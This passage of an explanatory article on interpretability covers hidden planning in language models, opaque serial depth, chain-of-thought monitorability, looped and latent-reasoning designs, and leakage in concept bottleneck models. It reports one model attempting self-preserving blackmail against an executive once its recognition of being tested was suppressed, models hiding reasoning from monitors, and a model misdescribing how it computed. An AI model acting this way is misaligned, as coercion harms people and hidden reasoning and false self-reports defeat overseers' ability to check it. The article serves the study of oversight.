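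The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", repeating the edit at different tokens. The edit affected the final word only at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", and suppressing "rabbit" led to a different lead-in that suited "habit".

In another test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the model changed the whole line to lead to the new word, writing "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

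Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the effect in a newer model with their own technique. After "The soldier marched into the night", the hidden states at the start of the next line contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light".

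Other models appear to plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. Predicting a later word with a probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes the same word and has nothing to plan.

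Researchers gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The largest model they analysed in detail, which has 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smallest models always produced "a". Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and strengthening those features corrected many of their mistakes. The planning in this task extends only one word ahead. On rhyming couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

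Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what hidden states contain with what models use, in three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word of a couplet's second line from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line followed the replacement rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even though the probe could predict the rhyming word from that state. These two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout.

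In Gemma, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which are separate units within the attention part of a layer. Changing only what these heads carried from the rhyming word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time. This is direct evidence that attention moves useful information between tokens below the last layer. However, Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so Gemma may have stored a sound rather than a particular word.

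The difference between Gemma and the other two models matters to someone reading a model's concepts. All three draw on hidden states below the last layer. In Qwen and Llama, those states belong to a word on the page, and a reader could guess that the next line will rhyme with it. Gemma instead uses a state at a line break, which has no sound of its own.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models tested, and more in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It also found that edits at the line break worked only in certain models, including Gemma3 27B. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states mainly contained information about the next few tokens on artificial grammar tasks, but also contained a lot about later steps on path-finding tasks.

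These experiments provide strong evidence that some models prepare specific words in advance, usually over a short distance, but much less evidence of long or elaborate plans. Several of the studies found more planning in larger models, and the strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any of those tested, so the results may understate how much current models plan.

### Work that disappears before the last layer

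The experiments on planning show that earlier hidden states influence later words, but they do not test whether a computation is still visible at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. They read the hidden states at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly".

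In earlier layers, the top words included "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers showed "nine", then "seven", the correct answer. In the final layers, the reading switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. Someone who read only the last layer would have seen the model copying a sentence about a painting, with no sign of the arithmetic.

More generally, the researchers also found that abstract content persisted from token to token between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, and that the layers after that mostly represented the next word. "Seven" may still have been present in the final state, but more weakly. The copying experiment also doesn't show that the model used the result for anything.

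Another of their experiments does show that the model uses a direction in its hidden states. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. While the model read this message, they added the direction for a word, such as "lightning", to its hidden states. The model mentioned the word only when it reached the part of its answer where it had to name the thought.

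Hidden states can carry the word from the user's message to a later point in the reply only through attention. To test this, the researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at copying this kind of content between tokens. Switching them off reduced the rate at which the model reported the implanted word from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions.

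None of the models in these experiments had a concept layer, so the results do not show whether a module like Steerling-8B's, which learns from labels on whole passages, would detect "rabbit" at a line break or "seven" in the middle of "crookedly". Researchers could test this by reading such a model's concepts at those points and then swapping hidden states between prompts, as Ma and Rui did.

### Does everything relevant surface in the end?

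One objection is that a reader who checks the last layer at every token should see everything that matters. On this view, a computation that affects an output must pass through the last layer at that moment, and one that never affects any output does no harm.

In the rabbit example, the plan can't make "furry" more likely without changing the last-layer state at the third token. If the readable layer accounts for all of that state, it will also account for the change. But only a change in the next-word scores has to pass through this layer, and very different computations can produce the same change.

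When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written, but the only visible result is a line break in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers among the top words in the hidden states while the model did this, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used the line's length in both cases, but even in the middle layers, the researchers could read it only when they asked about it.

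The "accountant" experiment shows how a last-layer explanation could attribute an output to the wrong step. Hanna and Ameisen repeated their edits while holding the model's other features fixed, so that "accountant" could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, because most of it had gone through later features that promote "a" or "an". An explanation of the final scores includes only direct contributions, so it would attribute the output mostly to those later features and little to the planned word that activated them.

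Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal the computation it used. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The same problem arises when the output looks reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was also having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its middle layers, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so the original refusals depended partly on the model recognising a test. The model wrote this down in its reasoning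 in 71% of the runs, so the recognition was not always hidden. But explaining a word in the refusal from the last layer would not show that the model might have acted differently if it had not recognised the test.

Effects can also surface long after the computation that caused them. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The implanted word "lightning" had no visible effect until the model reached the relevant part of its answer, and with a different question it might never have had one. Someone watching the last layer would have seen no sign of it until then, and would still have had to search the earlier hidden states to find its source. If the effect is an action, such as sending an email, the first readable sign may be the words that carry it out.

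## How long can hidden reasoning run between readable outputs?

Hidden computation can pass from token to token through the key-value cache, but it moves up at least one layer each time. The number of layers therefore limits how long it can run before it has to go through a written token.

### Thirty-two steps, then a token

Suppose a model has 32 layers and writes one token at a time. If layer 5 computes an intermediate result at the first token, layer 6 can use that result at any later token, layer 7 can build on the outcome at a token after that, and so on. The chain can have at most 32 steps, however many tokens it spans. In the lending office, a note that the officer writes in step 20 of one application can help only from step 21 of a later one, so no line of reasoning can run longer than 32 steps, however many notes the officer keeps.

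Writing a token lets the computation continue past this limit. The token's embedding enters below layer 1 at the next position and passes through the layers again. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of steps in a 32-layer model is 32 × 1,000 = 32,000, but any stretch longer than 32 has to pass through at least one token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base an argument for oversight on this property in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that if a task needs enough steps in sequence, a model has to do some of the work in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which people can read.

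A token also carries little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry at most about two kilobytes. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. However, the next position also depends on the cache, which still holds what the lower layers computed at earlier positions, and the new token may do little more than determine which of those results the model uses next. The text that a long chain of reasoning has to pass through therefore need not describe that reasoning.

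The sampled token limits how long hidden reasoning can run, with or without a concept layer before it, because later tokens cannot read the concept layer's output. The concept layer does give a view of options that the model scored but did not choose. Suppose a reply about putting all one's savings into a single stock continues with "the". The word reveals almost nothing, but a concept like "Risk and Danger" might be active at that position because it raised the scores of "volatile" and "risky", which the model did not choose. Developers can list such high-scoring alternatives in an ordinary model too, but the concept layer also groups them under named concepts and calculates how much each concept contributed to their scores.

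Readers can also follow these contributions across a whole reply. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes an experiment in which Steerling-8B answered 45 medical prompts with and without examples that encouraged it to recommend action. Where the examples made the model more overconfident, the largest changes were in concepts for procedures and general reasoning, not in medical ones. A reader learns more from this comparison than from any one word, but still can't see how the earlier layers turned the examples into overconfidence.

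### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Thirty-two steps can accomplish a lot because each layer works on thousands of numbers at many positions at once. Many tasks that look like long chains can also be done in fewer steps. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs takes only ten rounds, because each round roughly halves how many numbers are left. The limit therefore rules out only tasks that need many rounds even when any amount of work can be done in parallel.

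Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise proofs that describe transformers as circuits. In 2022, William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed that one idealised type of transformer can do no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on, and the depth stays the same however long the input is. Under other assumptions, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In both cases, there are problems that a transformer can't solve if it has to answer immediately, but may be able to solve if it can write out intermediate steps.

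Planning is probably one of these problems. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, and the best action now depends on what would be best later. Ordinary computers can solve such problems efficiently, but circuits of logarithmic depth cannot if certain widely believed conjectures hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

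These results are about inputs that can grow without limit, so they imply that a 32-layer model will fail on long enough versions of a problem, but not that it will fail at practical sizes. A model may also have memorised common cases or learned a rule of thumb that usually works. The proofs therefore give good reason to doubt that a model could work out a long, original plan in a single pass, but they don't rule out a short one.

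### Measuring the limit

The number of layers is only a rough measure of depth, because a layer contains many operations and new designs may not divide neatly into layers. Opaque serial depth instead counts the gates on the longest path between two readable points. Each gate takes at most two numbers as input, so adding 4,096 products requires 12 rounds of pairwise addition.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

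depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 2,400. A text of a million tokens would raise the figure only to 2,720, whereas doubling the layers would double it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, using slightly different gates. They found a depth of at most 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the upper bound was only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters. The true depths could be lower, because a more efficient circuit might do the same computation in fewer steps. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models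 that write out a chain of thought, and the depth of such models has grown slowly in recent years.

All these numbers depend on which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. Developers must not have added outputs that lack a meaning people can understand, or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues also exclude values that training adjusts to suit later layers. Steerling-8B's concept activations would probably fail this test because training can adjust them to improve token predictions. Information can also bypass them through the residual.

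Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a point could count as readable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. An accurate concept layer might qualify by that standard, but placing it directly before the head would still barely shorten the hidden path.

Low depth does not guarantee legible text. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's chain-of-thought tokens as readable even if ordinary training gradually garbles them. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate a model's depth before training it.

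### Designs that extend or remove the limit

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If a 32-layer model loops four times, a hidden chain of reasoning can be 128 steps long. A looped model need not be unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 separate layers, but looping makes it easy to add depth without adding parameters.

In one variant, all the loops share a key-value cache, so the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop stored at the previous token. Results can then return from the end of the computation to the beginning without passing through a token, so the longest hidden chain of reasoning grows with every token the model processes.

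Latent reasoning passes information from one forward pass to the next without converting it to a token. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer as the next input. In a 32-layer model, 1,000 such passes allow a chain of 32,000 layer steps with no readable output. Each hidden state fed back has room for tens of thousands of bits, compared with 17 for a token.

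A full-bandwidth transformer also passes a hidden state forward, but it writes ordinary text at the same time. The text may look like a normal chain of thought, but it does not limit the hidden chain, because information can bypass it through the hidden state. Another method, abstract chain of thought, still limits the information passed forward to what tokens can carry, but the model reasons in extra tokens that people cannot read because they have no assigned human meaning.

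A readable last layer could matter more in a latent-reasoning model than in a standard one. If the model passed only named concepts to its next step, with no residual, every chain of reasoning longer than one forward pass would have to go through those concepts. How much the concepts revealed would depend on whether they carried only what their names describe.

| Design, with 32 layers | What returns to the first layer | Longest hidden chain, counted in layers |
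|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A token | 32 |
| Transformer that loops four times | A token | 128 |
| Looped transformer with a shared cache | A token and stored results from later loops | Grows with every token |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | A hidden state | 32,000 |
| Masked diffusion that passes on only tokens | A partly filled block of tokens | 32 |
| Diffusion that also passes on hidden values, for 20 steps | Tokens and hidden values | 640 |

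Sheffield and colleagues rate the depth of recurrent models such as Mamba as only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer. Although these models carry a hidden state from each token to the next, the same calculation can be done in parallel, so their depth need not grow with every token.

Steerling-8B is a token-only diffusion model. If it fills one of its 64-position blocks in eight steps, eight tokens at a time, the longest chain through the whole block is 8 × 32 = 256 layers, compared with 64 × 32 = 2,048 for a model that writes the same tokens one by one. However, each step can pass more information to the next, because eight tokens carry up to 133 bits and the choice of which eight positions to fill can carry another 32.

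Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and continuous hidden values between steps, so its opaque serial depth grows with the number of steps. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion will make reasoning harder to follow even in models that pass on only tokens, because such a model can work on distant parts of a text at once and its half-finished drafts may look garbled. A diffusion model can therefore have the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary transformer and still leave a less useful record of its reasoning.

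### How much models do within the limit

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. One of its tests measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes among the models tested.

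These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not the number of steps inside the model. A model can explore in parallel the approaches a student might try in turn, or it can recall a similar problem. Still, the result shows that a model with limited serial depth can do a lot of hidden problem-solving.

Greater depth may explain part of the improvement. Sheffield and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

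Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, also matters. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Some architecture changes also improved this kind of reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover gathered more evidence of the link with perplexity and called on all frontier laboratories to publish their figures.

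If this link holds, hidden reasoning may soon improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data on 13 OpenAI models. Their log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so progress on other material may differ.

Researchers disagree about how much of Astra's behaviour comes from its architecture. Press reports before its release described it as a looped transformer, and Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers had noticed less reasoning in its visible text. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka examined whether looping was responsible. According to a summary published with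 a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he concluded that it was not. He considers it more likely that stronger models need to write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, but consider the public evidence consistent with depth being a significant factor.

A shorter chain of thought is weak evidence of hidden reasoning, because it may contain fewer false starts. The AISI test is more informative because it measures what a model can do with no written steps. But it does not separate the effect of looping from the effect of better pretraining.

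Experiments that vary only the number of loops are better suited to this question. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026) ran such experiments on the Ouro models. On most of its eight tasks, the models wrote about as much at every loop depth, so extra hidden depth did not simply replace writing in these models. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, changes in monitorability had no significant correlation with changes in the length of the chain of thought, so length would have been a poor measure of whether the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

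Developers can also hide reasoning deliberately, by training a model to do in one pass several steps that it used to write down. This doesn't change the model's opaque serial depth, because the model only makes fuller use of the layers it already has.

The limit is most useful for tasks that a model cannot do without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stress tests from 2025 in which models had to solve such tasks while hiding something from a monitor that read their reasoning, and they struggled to do both. AISI's results suggest that this protection now covers fewer tasks. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words.

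## How much can concepts carry beyond their labels?

Information theory uses bits to measure how much information a concept's activation carries, including anything beyond its label. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 200 equally likely bird species has about 7.6. The mutual information between a and b, written I(a; b), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

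### A limit that leaves plenty of room

If a model computes its output only from its concepts, the data processing inequality guarantees that

I(input; output) ≤ I(input; concepts)

Later processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. A cashier in the lending office who sees only the form can't know more about an applicant than the form contains. If the form had a single yes-or-no box, the cashier would learn at most one bit, however long the officer had studied the application.

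Real concept layers are much wider than that. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 attributes. Even with only yes-or-no values, these could carry up to 112 bits, while naming the species takes only 7.6. The inequality still holds, but it allows the concepts to carry a lot of information about the background or the light.

For Steerling-8B, the calculation starts with the number of ways to pick the active concepts. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the choice of 32 known concepts and the choice of 128 unknown ones can carry at most

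log₂ C(33,732, 32) ≈ 364 bits

log₂ C(101,196, 128) ≈ 1,412 bits

A token carries about 17 bits, so the choice of named concepts alone can carry as much information as 22 tokens, and the two choices together can carry as much as 107 tokens. If the model could also reliably set the strength of each of the 160 activations to one of 16 levels, it would gain another 4 bits per concept, or 640 bits in total.

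Without the cut-off at 32 concepts, the activations could carry far more information beyond the concepts' labels. Basu and colleagues write each known activation as σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights for that concept, and σ is the sigmoid function. Undoing the sigmoid turns each activation into a linear equation in the 4,096 numbers of h. There are 33,732 such equations, so anyone who had every activation to unlimited precision could normally solve for the entire hidden state.

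All of these figures are upper limits. They assume that the model uses every combination of concepts equally often, but in real text, concepts for mortgages and interest rates tend to appear together, while most random sets of 32 topics would never occur. The limits also don't apply to the output of Steerling-8B as released, because the residual brings the rest of the hidden state to the head. Measuring how much concepts carry beyond their labels takes experiments.

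### Defining leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct answer to the task, c is the set of true yes-or-no labels, and ĉ is the set of activations the model computes. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true labels are known. H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known too. The difference is the information about the answer that the activations add beyond the labels.

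Suppose the labelled attributes can't separate crows from ravens, so one bit of uncertainty remains. The model always predicts correctly that both birds have black wings, but its activation for "black wings" tends to be slightly higher for crows. If this difference identifies the right bird 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the leakage is 0.53 bits.

In a language model, y would be the next token. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. This would count as leakage if the variable's activation helped predict "he" or "she" in passages already known to be about sport.

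The crow example depends on the model passing on a graded value, which researchers call a soft concept. A hard concept is rounded to yes or no before the rest of the model receives it. Rounding removes the small differences in value between crows and ravens, but it doesn't remove all leakage, because the detector's mistakes can follow a pattern that helps with the task.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo also propose a way to locate leakage. They build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, using only the true labels. Where those questions can't separate a group of examples further, they add questions about activations, such as whether the model is more than 80% confident in a concept. Any improvement measures the leakage in that group. This is more useful to an auditor than one average for the entire model, because leakage may be concentrated in the few cases where the labels are least informative.

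### What early experiments found

The early evidence comes from small image models. It explains how leakage arises, but it is little help in estimating how much occurs in a large language model.

Mahinpei and colleagues set up a task in which the concepts should have been useless. A model had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset contained no fours or fives, so both labels were always "no". The researchers first trained the concept detector without reference to the task, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the detector's activations. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

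Training did not reward the detector for telling odd digits from even ones. Its activations still helped with this task because they depend on how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which varies with the shape of the digit. The activations therefore arranged the images roughly along the main direction in which the digits differ, and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

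Even meaningless concepts can leak information in this way. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined concepts by dividing the space of images at random, and found that leakage increased with the number of these concepts. Even when they rounded the values to yes or no, a modest number of random concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. A list of 33,732 concepts could therefore describe a hidden state in detail even if many of the names were wrong.

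A further experiment tested whether adding unlabelled concepts would stop the labelled ones from carrying extra information. The task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had labels for only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network that received the two true labels scored 0.875. A jointly trained concept model scored 0.999, so its two labelled neurons must have carried information about the third number. The researchers then added an unlabelled neuron that could have represented the third number, but it did not do so consistently and sometimes picked up information about the labelled concepts instead.

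Removing correlations between the neurons didn't solve the problem either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still share information. These results suggest that neither Steerling-8B's unknown concepts nor its penalty on overlap would guarantee that its named concepts carry only the information their labels describe.

Later experiments on the bird photographs showed how much leakage can improve a model's accuracy. They used 109 attributes and kept each photograph's own annotations, which are messier than the species-wide attributes in the original study. With sequential training, where the concept detector learns without regard to species, the model identified about 40% of the birds. Joint training, which lets the species task reshape the concepts, raised this to about 70%. But when the true labels replaced the predicted concepts, accuracy was about 30% for sequential training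 and only 15% for joint training. The jointly trained model had become more accurate by using its concepts in a way that no longer matched their labels.

Separately trained models encoded this extra information in similar ways. The second half of one model could use the concepts from another model's first half with only a modest loss of accuracy. These models all started from the same pretrained image network, which probably explains the similarity, since it disappeared when models were trained from scratch. Most of the extra information was in attributes whose labels rarely vary, where the activation would otherwise convey little.

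Nearly all of Steerling-8B's known concepts could carry extra information in this way, because few apply to any one passage. Keeping only the 32 strongest activations would remove the small values that could carry it, if the residual did not restore them.

### Is leakage a defect?

By 2026, researchers agreed that concept models leak but disagreed about whether they should.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training method allows leakage because it rewards each concept value for predicting its label but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single concept value could encode the entire input and still predict its label.

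To measure the problem, they left some facts about each image out of the concept list and tested whether the concept layer contained them anyway. They measured the share of the uncertainty about a hidden fact that the layer removes, beyond what the true labels already reveal. In Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, the task is to name a shape, and the hidden facts include the colours of the floor and wall. They also trained a version with an added penalty that pushes each concept value to depend only on its label.

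| Images | Hidden information, standard concept model | Hidden information, strictest penalty | Task accuracy, standard concept model | Task accuracy, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (artificial objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
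| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the tests in the first two rows, every model predicted the labelled concepts perfectly, so checking concept accuracy would not have exposed a problem. But on Shapes3D, the standard model named the shape correctly every time, while the penalised version did so in only 30% of cases. Most of the standard model's success must have come from information outside the labels.

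Leakage was much smaller on photographs of birds and animals, but the standard concept model still retained about as much hidden information there as an ordinary network with no concepts. The concept layer also kept information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, it removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which has nothing to do with the shape. The definition based on y would miss this information because it counts only what helps predict the answer.

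Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) makes the opposing case in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, nobody can reliably identify a reptile from a list that omits scales. A model limited to the listed concepts will then perform badly, so a useful model needs another way to get the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

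The condition of sufficiency requires the additional information R to supply everything about the answer that the labels omit:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

where x is the input. Localisation requires the information about each named concept to stay in the part of the model that people edit when they correct that concept. If information about wing colour also sat in R, correcting "black wings" would change only one of the two copies.

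Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model to identify bird species using only 22 named attributes and 500 unlabelled activations. Training included an extra penalty for misidentifying species when all the attributes had been corrected. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 attributes. The two models predicted the attributes almost equally well, scoring 93.7 and 93.9 out of 100.

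The two models also appeared to use the attributes in the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five activations with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two restricted models trained from different random starts. Without the extra penalty, the leaky model shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that a model can use unlabelled information without distorting its named concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its predictions. Hundreds of unlabelled activations with small weights can together contribute a lot, and something outside the 22 attributes must account for the extra 26 percentage points. Someone reading the top five concepts would get almost the same explanation from both models, even though one is right far more often for reasons the explanation omits.

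How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is forbidden seems to depend on how complete its concept list is. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) used all 112 bird attributes and found that switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 67.3%. Park's own hard-concept design, which also learns which attributes tend to occur together, reached 72.4%, and Park reports that it doesn't leak. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less leakage and higher accuracy from penalizing the information that concepts carry. These results are encouraging for tasks with a good list of concepts, but next-word prediction isn't one of them, since no practical list covers everything that affects the choice of a word.

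### Corrections that make a model worse

Benign leakage is supposed to still let people improve the result by correcting a concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that its two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, do not ensure this. They constructed cases where localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired, yet correcting a wrong concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

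The lending office example shows how this can happen. Suppose the officer often ticks "low income" by mistake for self-employed applicants, and the cashier finds out from a sealed envelope who is self-employed. The cashier learns to treat "low" as "high" for these applicants. If a supervisor then corrects the box to "high", the cashier may wrongly reverse that entry too. The correction then makes the decision worse, because the cashier had learned to use the envelope to compensate for the officer's mistakes.

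Verghese and colleagues tested how common such harm is with 80 sets of 50 bird attributes. For each model, they corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models did slightly better once every attribute was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's error at some point rose above its level before any correction. A second penalty, aimed at individual corrections, reduced this to 51.4%. Overall accuracy stayed close to 78%.

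Most of the harm was small, and the second penalty cut the average worst-case harm along a path by 93%. Harm tended to be greater when the attributes explained less about the species. These findings matter for language models because their concept lists are long and incomplete. Any correction to Steerling-8B, for example, will cover only some of its 33,732 concepts.

Whether leakage counts as benign therefore depends partly on what people want from the concepts. Those who want an accurate model that usually responds well to corrections may accept it. But even benign leakage defeats the purpose if the concepts are meant to limit or fully report what reaches the output, because sufficiency requires the concepts to carry all the information missing from the labels.

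### How good are the leakage tests?

A common test compares each concept's activation with its true label. Concept-to-label leakage for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The score is zero if the activation reveals no more about the answer than the label does. If a perfect label for "black wings" removes 10% of the uncertainty about the species and the model's activation removes 15%, the score is 0.05. Researchers average the scores over all concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) pairs this measure with inter-concept leakage, which is the information that two activations share beyond what their labels share.

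Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) applied the first measure to several designs in *CBM-Bench*, a collection of tests. They found more leakage from soft concepts than from hard ones, and less leakage when models predicted their concepts more accurately. Better concept detectors may therefore reduce leakage, but accuracy alone doesn't eliminate it, since leakage remained on Shapes3D despite perfect concept scores.

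A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores from one training run of each of four designs. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, the energy-based concept model, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. But in Almudévar and colleagues' test on Shapes3D, this type of model retained 47.1% of the hidden information, more than an ordinary network did.

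The same problem could arise in a language model with a residual. Its named concepts might score well on leakage because the information that matters passes through the residual instead. A leakage score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the output depends on the concepts.

Averaging over single concepts can also understate the total leakage. With thousands of concepts, a tiny amount in each could add up to a lot, and the test misses information that several concepts carry only in combination.

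Researchers can't calculate leakage exactly for real models, so they estimate it by training a classifier to extract the information that concepts carry beyond their labels. The classifier may miss information that is there, so a high estimate is more convincing than a low one. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested one such estimate, mainly on artificial data where they controlled the leakage. The estimate followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the type of classifier.

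### What the logits still contain

Information that a task doesn't need can survive even beyond the point where a concept layer would sit. Researchers at Apple tested this in *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) with three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They gave each model a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and told it to answer in one word.

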